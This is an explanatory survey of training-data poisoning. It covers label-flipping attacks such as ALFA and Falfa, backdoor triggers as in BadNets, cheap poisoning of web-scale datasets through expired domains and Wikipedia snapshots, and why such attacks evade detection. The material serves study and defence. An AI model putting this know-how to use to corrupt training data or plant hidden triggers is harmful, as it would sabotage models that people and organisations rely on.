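# Training-data poisoning by flipped labels and small input changes, and what makes it detectable

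## What is training-data poisoning?

Training-data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. The attacker alters some of those examples or adds new ones, the victim trains as usual, and the finished model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and disguises an input to the trained model. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, points out that poisoning tends to last longer because the fault is in the model itself. An attacker can mislabel examples, or keep the labels and change the inputs slightly, and a defender has to look for quite different traces in each case.

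### How each example pulls on the model

Take a small classifier for handwritten digits. Each training example pairs a picture, which the computer holds as 784 brightness values (28 rows of 28), with a label from 0 to 9. The classifier has a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and turns any picture $x$ into a probability for each digit. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how badly those probabilities fit the label $y$. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

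$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Training usually finds $\theta$ in small steps. At each step, the algorithm works out which small change to $\theta$ would lower each example's loss, then moves $\theta$ in the average of those directions. Each example has weight $1/n$ in that average, but some pull much harder than others. Under the usual logarithmic loss, an example whose label already gets 99% probability pulls on the classifier's scores about a hundredth as hard as one whose label gets almost none. In some models, a comfortably fitted example has no pull at all. A few examples that clash with the rest can therefore affect the result out of proportion to their number, and poisoning depends on this.

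### Early work

Theorists studied the problem first. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the study of learning against an adversary to Michael Kearns's work of 1993. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, credit Leslie Valiant with raising the question in 1985. In Kearns and Li's model, each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability that an adversary supplies it. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct answer and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li asked how high that probability can go before every learning algorithm fails.

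Later theory distinguishes this "malicious noise" from "nasty noise". *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines malicious noise as letting the adversary corrupt only randomly selected examples, while nasty noise lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt.

Practical attacks came out of computer security research in the 2000s. Spam filters were a natural target because anyone can add to their training data by sending email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score, roughly the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, which the victim correctly labels as spam. If a word occurs in 10 of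 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones, its score is 0.17. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing that word, the score rises to 0.69.

If an attacker does this with a whole dictionary, the filter starts to mistake legitimate mail for spam. Nelson and colleagues found that 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless for most people. In a narrower version, which they called the focused attack, the attacker filled the messages with words expected in one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the target's words, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

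That paper also restates a taxonomy that Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker influences training ("causative", which covers all poisoning) or only probes the finished model ("exploratory"), whether the attack lets bad items through or blocks good ones, and whether it targets something specific or everything.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, replaced hand-built attacks with calculated ones. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attack starts with a copy of a real digit under a flipped label, such as a 7 labelled as 1. It computes how small changes to each pixel would shift the trained boundary, changes the image slightly in the most damaging direction, retrains, and repeats. With 100 training digits, one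 such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figure already includes the damage from a randomly flipped label, so the increase comes from the calculated pixel changes. These figures are from example runs. Over repeated runs, Biggio and colleagues found that error rose steadily as they added attack points, but the results varied a lot.

The same idea covers much of what came later. If $D$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples and $V$ a set of clean test examples, the attacker solves

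$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V;\hat\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p;\theta)$$

That is one optimisation problem nested inside another. The victim minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training data, and the attacker chooses the poison that makes the trained model perform as badly as possible on $V$. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses this form as a common framework for the field. Solving the problem exactly for a neural network takes a lot of computation, because every change to the poison changes the trained model. Many attacks on neural networks therefore use shortcuts.

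### What attackers change, and what they want

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. In a label flip, the attacker replaces the correct label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. A perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for people to notice. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers both in one formal model, with one budget for changes to inputs and another for changes to labels. Setting either budget to zero limits the attacker to the other kind of change. A looser version of the model lets the attacker replace whole examples.

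In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have labels that do not fit their content, while in a clean-label attack the labels look right to a person. By that definition, the 2008 spam attack was already a clean-label attack, because the messages really were spam.

An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the model's error on inputs in general. A targeted attack tries to cause an error on one or a few chosen inputs, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square, and behave normally otherwise. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a practical drawback of backdoors is that the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input, to add the trigger.

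In targeted and backdoor attacks, the attacker instead wants low loss both on $V$, so that ordinary accuracy survives, and on the chosen or triggered inputs labeled with the attacker's answers. This is easier to achieve than general failure. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that an indiscriminate attack has to change predictions over a good part of the data, which requires a substantial change to the model.

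The table sorts attacks by what the attacker controls and by the attacker's aim. It also covers attackers who add whole examples, and where they fall depends on whether they can choose the label too.

| Attacker controls | Indiscriminate | Targeted | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | Random or optimised label flips | Label flips within one subgroup | None in the survey by Cinà and colleagues |
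| Inputs only | Faint noise on much of the training set; spam dictionary attack | Feature collision; gradient matching; focused spam attack | Clean-label triggers, such as a faint wave pattern |
| Inputs and labels | Optimised points, as against support vector machines | Optimised points aimed at chosen inputs | Visible or blended trigger plus the attacker's label |

In feature collision, the attacker perturbs a correctly labelled picture until it nearly matches the target in feature space, the numerical representation of inputs that a model computes internally. The model then gives both the same label. In gradient matching, the attacker crafts the poisoned examples so that training on them shifts the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with a wrong label would.

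Some of these attacks are less practical than others. Cinà and colleagues note that the faint-noise attacks on neural networks need to alter a high fraction of the training set, which they consider a very demanding assumption. They leave open whether indiscriminate poisoning can seriously damage neural networks in realistic conditions.

### What attackers know and where they get in

A white-box attacker knows the victim's data, model and training procedure. This is seldom realistic, but defenders should test against it because it is the worst case. An attacker with less knowledge can collect similar data, train a stand-in model, design the poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. Biggio and colleagues assumed knowledge of the actual training set but suggested this kind of substitution for real settings. Some targeted attacks also need the exact input that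 the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and there is no reason to expect them to work on other pictures of the same object. Attacks made with less knowledge can be weaker. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that earlier attacks using only the training data were weak and often failed against deep networks.

Attackers have several fairly easy ways to reach training data. Organisations that cannot afford to collect and label their own data pay crowds of online workers to label it, scrape the web, or download datasets that other people have published. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search, a dirty-label attack that took no technical skill. Systems such as spam filters, which keep retraining on what users send them, give an attacker a new chance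 to add poisoned data each time they retrain.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated how much it would cost an attacker to control part of the largest public datasets. LAION-400M is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions for about 400 million pictures, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains on the list have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, depending on the dataset.

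Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, which uses Wikipedia. Many people train on snapshots of the site, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if Wikipedia's editors, who undo most vandalism within minutes, remove it from the live page. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. After they warned the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks, which let a user confirm that a downloaded picture is the one the maintainer first indexed.

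The expired-domain attack is hard to place in the table because the buyer of a domain can replace the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. If the new picture does not match the old caption, the result is a dirty-label example even though nobody changed a label.

### Measuring success

Three numbers describe most experiments. The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs. The attack success rate, used for targeted and backdoor attacks, is the share of targeted or triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compute it for a backdoor by adding the trigger only to test pictures outside the attacker's chosen class, since a picture already in that class would count as a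 success even without a backdoor. For an indiscriminate attack, success is the fall in clean accuracy.

Cinà and colleagues call a poison rate of up to 10% of the training set "small", while Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on web-scale data that work at 0.001%. The rate counts examples regardless of size. In the spam experiments, attack messages made up 2% of the training set but contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

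### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Researchers often call an attack stealthy without saying who or what fails to notice it. The word may mean that a person who inspects a poisoned example sees nothing wrong. Clean-label attacks aim for this, and *SAGE* notes that they survive an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label. This helps an attacker only if someone inspects the data, and Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers do not need it against web-scale datasets, which are too large for people to check by hand.

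The word may also mean that the poisoned examples pass a statistical test on the data, of the kind defenders use for data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious examples before training. A person's verdict is a poor guide here. A spam message containing an entire English dictionary has the right label, but a simple check on message length would pick it out. Calculated attacks can fail in the same way. Frederickson and colleagues reran a published attack that picks its poisoned points for maximum damage and found that the points ended up far from the real data, where basic outlier detection caught them. (A statistical test also flags some innocent examples, so passing it is a matter of degree.)

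Poisoning may also be hard to detect because the trained model gives normal test results. The most common test measures accuracy on clean data that the defender has held out. An indiscriminate attack lowers this accuracy, so the more it succeeds, the more clearly the test reveals it. Cinà and colleagues consider such an attack unworkable when the victim has hired the attacker to train the model, because the victim would check the accuracy and reject the model.

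A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. Khan and Abusaqer put a white square in the corner of 5% of their training digits and relabelled those digits as 0, which anyone looking through the images could have spotted. One of their models, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), classified 94.75% of clean test digits correctly before the attack and 94.80% after it, but it classified every test digit with the square as 0.

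## What does a model learn from flipped labels?

Label flipping leaves the training images unchanged but gives some of them wrong labels. The damage to the model depends heavily on which images are mislabeled, and it can be surprisingly small if the flips are random.

### Random and one-sided flips

Take a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the probability that a given input belongs to class 1. An ideal classifier answers 1 whenever $p$ is above one half. Now let every label flip with probability $r$, whatever its class. A training label of 1 can be a true 1 that survived, with probability $(1-r)p$, or a 0 that flipped, with probability $r(1-p)$. In the poisoned data, the probability of class 1 is therefore

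$$\tilde p = (1-r)p + r(1-p) = (1-2r)p + r$$

At $r = 0.2$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56. Both move towards 0.5 without crossing it, and a probability of 0.5 stays the same. This pattern holds for any $r$ below 0.5, so the ideal classifier makes the same decisions as before, but with less confidence. This result is well known, and *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) uses it as the starting point for a study of neural networks.

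If wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes, the true label remains the most common one up to a limit that rises with the number of classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives this limit as a wrong-label share of $(C-1)/C$ for $C$ classes, which is 90% for ten digits. With 80% of labels wrong, 20% of the 7s are still labeled 7, while each of the other nine digits accounts for about 9% of their labels.

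An attacker who flips labels in only one direction gets a different result. If class-1 labels become 0 with probability $r$ and class-0 labels stay as they are, $p$ becomes $(1-r)p$. The classifier still answers 1 when this number exceeds one half, which now requires

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-r)}$$

At $r = 0.2$, the boundary moves to 0.625, and every input with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.625 gets the wrong prediction. If the classes are equally common, the attacker has flipped 10% of all labels, half as many as in the random case. At $r = 0.5$, the boundary reaches 1 and the classifier never predicts 1.

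A defender who knew $r$ could undo this by answering 1 whenever the poisoned probability exceeds $(1-r)/2$, or 0.4 in the example. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves a more general result, in which changing the loss function corrects for different flip rates in the two classes. But a defender is unlikely to know the rates an attacker used. Testing on held-out data with the same kind of flips isn't a safe alternative either. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that such a test is guaranteed to rank classifiers correctly only if the noise is even across classes and inputs, and below the $(C-1)/C$ limit.

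One-sided flips are easy to overlook when they affect a rare class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a vehicle classifier whose training data contained about 3% trucks. After the attacker relabelled 48 trucks as cars (0.5% of the training set), the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, up from about zero. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, since misclassifying every example of a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower accuracy by at most 3 points.

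But the boundary shift can't explain all of this. The figures imply roughly 290 trucks in the training set, so the attacker flipped about one in six. By the formula above, that moves the boundary only to 0.6. Flipping four times as many labels didn't raise the success rate either. The model had probably learned such a rare class only weakly, which would also explain why losing it didn't measurably reduce accuracy.

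### Where the argument breaks down

The calculation assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to follow the true boundary. Real training sets are finite, so random flips can cluster by chance. Suppose a model classifies each input by a majority vote among nearby training examples, all of which truly belong to class 1, and 20% of labels are flipped at random. Wrong labels will be in the majority about 6% of the time with 5 neighbours, but only about once in 2,700 votes with 25. Most of the errors caused by random flips therefore occur where examples are sparse.

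In simple models, a separate problem is that a few flipped labels far from the decision boundary can outweigh many correct ones near it. A straight line between two irregular groups is a compromise among all the points, and common loss functions give a misclassified point more weight the further it lies on the wrong side. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, isn't robust even to uniform random flips. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 7 points for logistic regression and by less than one point for a random forest.

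Some simple models are, in theory, immune to random label flips. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) considers a classifier whose weights are the average of the training inputs, with the inputs of one class negated. Random flips at rate $r$ multiply this average by $1-2r$, which shortens it but keeps its direction, so the decisions don't change. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* describes a similar guarantee, which also needs infinite data, for "symmetric" losses, whose values sum to the same total over all possible labels whatever the model predicts.

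### Why some flips do more harm than others

Logistic regression shows what a single flip does during training. The model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic loss, the gradient for one example, the direction in weight space that raises its loss fastest, is

$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

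With the label $y = 1$, the gradient for an example is $(\sigma(w\cdot x) - 1)\,x$, and with $y = 0$ it is $\sigma(w\cdot x)\,x$. Flipping the label from 1 to 0 therefore adds exactly the input vector $x$ to that example's gradient, and flipping it from 0 to 1 subtracts $x$. This change doesn't depend on the current weights, so it is the same whatever probability the model predicted. Training then moves the weights against the gradient.

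An attacker with a fixed number of flips is therefore choosing which input vectors to add or subtract, and their total matters more than any single one. At the start of training, when all weights are zero, random flips at rate $r$ shorten the average step by the factor $1-2r$ and leave its direction unchanged, just as with the averaging classifier. At 20% flips, the average first step is 60% as long. Flipped inputs also push the weights sideways, at right angles to the average step, but when the flips are random these pushes mostly cancel. If 100 flipped inputs each push the weights sideways by one unit, the pushes typically add up to about 10 units when their directions are random, but to 100 when the attacker picks inputs whose pushes line up.

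This also explains why the boundary moves in the one-sided case. Inputs to such a model usually include a constant entry of 1, whose weight sets the model's overall leaning towards class 1. Each flip from 1 to 0 lowers that weight and each flip from 0 to 1 raises it, so the effects cancel when random flips are balanced and accumulate when flips are one-sided.

In a support vector machine, the choice of which example to flip also matters because an example well inside its own side doesn't affect the boundary until its label is flipped, and then it has as much influence as any single example can have. One attack in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) exploits this. It tends to flip examples that the clean model classifies reliably, and it coordinates the flips in the two classes to rotate the boundary as far as possible.

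### Attacks that choose their flips

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces the main ideas about label flipping to a 2011 paper by Biggio and colleagues, who tried both random and chosen flips against support vector machines. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, introduced the attack that later papers most often use for comparison.

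The attacker in that paper wants the set of flips that leads to the worst trained classifier. Finding it exactly is hopeless even for small datasets. Choosing 20 labels out of 300 allows more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and Xiao and colleagues gave up on an exhaustive search after a month. They solved an easier problem instead:

$$\min_{S'} \; g(S', f_{S'}) - g(S', f_S)$$

Here $S$ is the clean training set, $S'$ is the same set with some labels flipped, $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$ are the classifiers trained on each, and $g$ is the loss plus a penalty for complexity. The attacker looks for labels that have a high loss under the clean classifier but a low loss under the poisoned one. The ALFA algorithm alternates between choosing labels given the current classifier and retraining the classifier on those labels, and it usually converges within ten rounds.

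Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels in several ways to see how much the choice of labels mattered. "Nearest" flips the labels closest to the boundary, as a careless labeller might, and "furthest" flips the labels of the most obvious examples. The table gives the error on 800 clean test points from two artificial patterns, one that a straight line can separate and one that needs a curve.

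| Pattern and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

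Random flips barely changed accuracy where a straight boundary matched a straight pattern, but lowered it by 5 points where the straight boundary didn't fit the pattern, roughly as the theory would suggest. The curved boundary on the curved pattern also lost 4 points, though some of that loss is probably chance, since there were only 100 examples. ALFA greatly reduced accuracy in every row.

On ten real datasets, Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels an attacker must flip to make a classifier no better than guessing. For a classifier with a curved boundary trained on 200 examples from one of these, a DNA dataset, the attacker had to flip 41% of the labels when choosing at random, 32% with the furthest-first rule and 17% with ALFA. With straight boundaries, ALFA mostly lost its advantage over the furthest-first rule, which needed fewer flips on several datasets. A support vector machine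 that Biggio's group had designed to withstand random label noise still failed badly against ALFA.

These training sets are very small. With curved boundaries, the share of labels that ALFA needed to flip generally rose as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, going from 4.3% to 9.6% on a seismic dataset. The follow-up by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used 500 examples from each of five real datasets and still found a large gap. At 20% flips, their attacks drove the error to almost 50%, while random flips and the two distance rules hardly reached 30%. They also found that a curved boundary could increase the damage, because a few well-placed flips can bend it locally.

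Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, carried the same objective over to neural networks. They chose tabular data (rows of measurements, such as medical records) because a person needs expertise to tell whether a label in such data is right. Their attack, Falfa, exploits a convenient property of the logarithmic loss. If $p_i$ is the clean model's probability of class 1 for example $i$, $p'_i$ the poisoned model's, and $y'_i$ the label to choose, the objective becomes

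$$\min_{y'} \sum_i y'_i \left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \log\frac{p'_i}{1-p'_i}\right)$$

The labels appear only as multipliers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Falfa starts from random flips, trains a model on them and checks where that model differs most from the clean one. It then moves the flips to where they reinforce this difference, retrains, and repeats until the labels stop changing, which takes two rounds on average.

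Chang and colleagues tested Falfa on ten datasets with 10% of labels flipped. Random flips lowered the neural network's accuracy by 1 point on average. Falfa lowered it by 2.3 to 11.6 points, depending on the dataset. The average drop across all ten was 7.6 points for Falfa and 7.4 for ALFA, so Falfa does about as much damage as ALFA. But Falfa is faster. On the slowest dataset, it took 22 seconds and ALFA took nearly 7 minutes.

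As random flips increase, accuracy on the poisoned training data falls along with test accuracy, which might warn the person training the model. The objective in Falfa and ALFA favors labels that the poisoned model can fit, in effect replacing the original problem with a different one that is easy to learn. Accuracy on the poisoned data therefore stays high while test accuracy drops.

### Flips compared with direct gradient attacks

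In distributed training, many workers compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them, usually by averaging. A malicious worker can send the server any vector, which gives it much more power than flipping labels would. The most recent work, *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), tests whether an attacker who can only flip labels can do comparable damage.

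Their attacker sees the model's current parameters, controls the labels of a share $k$ of the data, and may flip a share $b$ of those labels. At each round of training, it picks the flips that make the combined gradient align as little as possible with the clean gradient. With two classes, a flip from 1 to 0 adds $x$ to the gradient, as derived above, so the best examples to flip are those whose $x$ points most strongly against the clean gradient. With more classes, a flip adds $x$ to the gradient for the old class's weights and subtracts it from the gradient for the new class's. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that ranking examples this way is optimal for any single round when the server averages the gradients, but they don't prove that it is optimal over a whole training run.

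Chosen flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Flipping 5% of labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Access to more of the data also helped the attacker more than extra flips within a narrow slice of it. With the same number of flips, an attacker who can choose among more examples usually does more harm, because the most damaging examples are rare.

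El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi then replaced the average with rules meant to resist malicious workers, such as taking the median of each coordinate, but the flips still worked. On a small neural network, they did almost as much damage as "Little is Enough", an established attack in which malicious workers send made-up gradients. The gradients from flipped labels were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% larger than honest ones, so a server that rejects unusually large gradients would rarely catch them.

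All this flatters label flipping somewhat. The attacker knows the model's state at every moment and chooses new flips each round, which suits a compromised worker in a live system. Someone who poisons a published dataset has to choose once, in advance, and can't adjust. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect the attack to weaken if the attacker has to rely on a stand-in model. (Flips can serve other aims too: Jha and colleagues showed in 2023 that flipped labels alone can plant a backdoor.)

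### How deep networks memorise wrong labels

*ChronoSelect* (2025) describes early work showing that standard deep networks can memorise an entire dataset with random labels. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues reported that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and only later fit the labels that contradict those patterns.

The gradients from thousands of correctly labelled 7s point in much the same direction, so they add up. Those from randomly mislabelled 7s point in nine different directions and largely cancel. The network can fit the mislabelled 7s only by learning something specific to each picture, which is probably why it takes longer to fit them.

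In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on 60,000 handwritten digits for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They gave some digits a wrong label, chosen evenly from the other nine, and repeated each condition ten times.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Wrong labels memorised at epoch 200 |
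| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96.2% |
| 100% | – | – | 0.5% | 96.2% |

With 40% of the training labels wrong, the network still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images at epoch 5, and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 20, when test accuracy was already falling.

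After 200 epochs, test accuracy was close to the share of correct labels, or a little above it. A network would get about that accuracy if it gave each new digit the label of a single similar training digit, even if that label was wrong. Tolerance for random noise therefore depends largely on when training stops. Baygorrea and Gomes found that stopping at the best accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples, some of them mislabelled, gave a test accuracy at most 0.4 points below that of the best epoch with up to 60% wrong labels, and 2 points below with 80%. Training to the end left it between 12 and 66 points below.

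Accuracy in the last row of the table is below the 10% expected from guessing because every training label was wrong. Such labels still show which digit each picture isn't, and the network learned to avoid the true answer. When the researchers instead drew labels completely at random, so that some were right by chance, test accuracy was 10.1%.

Stopping early gives less protection against one-sided flips than against even noise, because the network learns the wrong pattern before the memorisation phase. Baygorrea and Gomes also replaced 40% of the labels with the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. The correct label still had a 60% majority, but a single wrong label now had 40%, compared with about 4% for each wrong digit under even noise. After one epoch, the network gave the attacker's label for 21% of the mislabelled digits, against 0.8% under even noise at the same rate. It made nearly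 as many of these mistakes on correctly labelled digits, so it wasn't memorising individual pictures. It had learned "some 3s are 4s" as a general pattern, as early as it learned any other.

Even with random flips, the order of learning depends on how the model is trained. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks trained on arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. The networks in that study used full-batch training, in which each step averages over the entire dataset, whereas most training uses small random batches. In full-batch training, a wrong label can contribute a larger gradient than a correct one, as clashing examples tend to do. The same order appeared with handwritten digits. Defences that treat late-learned examples as suspicious would fail in such a case.

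Memorising wrong labels doesn't always ruin what a model has learned. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on addition problems, some labelled with wrong sums. The models first gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled problems, then memorised the wrong sums, and still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. By contrast, the digit network of Baygorrea and Gomes became less accurate on new digits as it memorised wrong labels, and lost more accuracy when more labels were wrong. Addition follows an exact rule, and a model can perhaps store exceptions without disturbing it, while a digit classifier has to judge every new picture by its resemblance to old ones.

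Some of the lost accuracy may also be recoverable. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) builds on experiments by Ketha and Ramaswamy, who attached simple classifiers to the internal layers of networks that had memorised shuffled labels. These classifiers could generalise better than the networks' own outputs. Earlier work by Stephenson and colleagues suggests that memorisation happens in the later layers. The earlier layers may therefore still represent the inputs usefully after the network starts giving wrong answers.

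## How do added marks create a hidden response?

A network fits a randomly mislabelled picture by learning details of that picture, which seldom help it with others. If an attacker instead puts the same small mark on every mislabelled picture and gives them all the same wrong label, the network can fit them more easily by learning one rule, that the mark means that label. The rule also applies to new pictures, so the mark becomes a trigger for that label.

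### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this attack on neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). They considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and checks the result only on held-out data. The attacker copies some training images, adds a trigger to the copies, changes their labels and trains the model on both the originals and the copies. In the first experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit.

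Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the marked digits failed to get the attacker's label. In another version, the attacker's label was one higher than the true digit, so that a marked 3 would be classified as a 4. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of these marked digits.

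The researchers then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% without the attack. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

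The backdoor partly survived retraining. A user who adapts a model to a new task often keeps its early layers and retrains only the last few. Gu and colleagues did this with a backdoored network trained on US signs, retraining it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on those with the trigger. The trigger lowered the accuracy of a network trained only on clean data from 72.7% to just 70.2%.

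In the digit network, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present. Some detectors look for this kind of difference in a model's internal features.

### A model with one extra input

The logistic regression model from the previous section shows how this works. Give it one extra input $m$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the weight on that input. The model's probability of class 1 is then $\sigma(w\cdot x + vm)$, and the part of an example's gradient that affects $v$ is

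$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \big(\sigma(w\cdot x + vm) - y\big)\,m$$

For a clean example, $m = 0$, so the example has no effect on $v$, and $v$ has no effect on the prediction. The weight can grow to any size without changing any clean prediction, so an accuracy test on clean data can't reveal it.

Only the poisoned examples train $v$. Suppose the attacker takes an image of class 0, adds the trigger and labels it 1. If the image's content gives it a score $w\cdot x$ of −3, the model starts with a 5% probability for class 1, and the example pulls $v$ upwards with a strength of 0.95. Once $v$ passes 3, the model predicts class 1, as the attacker intended. At $v = 6$, the total score is +3, the probability is 95% and the pull has dropped to 0.05. Only a penalty on large weights, if the victim uses one in training, pulls $v$ back down.

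The poisoned example also shifts the ordinary weights $w$, just as a flipped label would. But this effect shrinks as the trigger's weight $v$ grows, whereas a flipped label without a trigger keeps shifting $w$ for as long as the model's prediction differs from it. Because $v$ eventually accounts for the wrong labels, $w$ can stay close to its value under clean training.

The corner pixel in the digit experiments is a real example of such an input, since Gu and colleagues checked that it is always dark in clean images. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves more generally that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier along a direction in which the clean data never vary. The number of poisoned examples this requires grows with the number of inputs and with how reliable the backdoor has to be, but it doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

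A linear model can't reproduce the attack in *BadNets* that turns every digit into the next one, and 9 into 0, however. In a linear model, the trigger adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the digit. It would have to add more to 1's score than to 0's, more to 2's than to 1's, and so on up to 9, and then more to 0's than to 9's, which is impossible. The neural network must have combined the trigger with the digit it recognised.

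### Where the trigger works best

Most natural images vary at least a little in every direction, so a trigger usually overlaps with some of that variation. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed linear models under these conditions and proved, for one common loss function, that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction in which the clean data vary least. The classifier gets little information from that direction, so little counteracts the trigger.

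They also found that a stronger trigger in training can make the attack weaker. If the attacker adds the trigger at strength $\alpha$, and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the model's learned weight in the trigger's direction is approximately

$$v(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and depend on the data, the poison rate and the penalty on large weights. The weight rises with $\alpha$ at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls.

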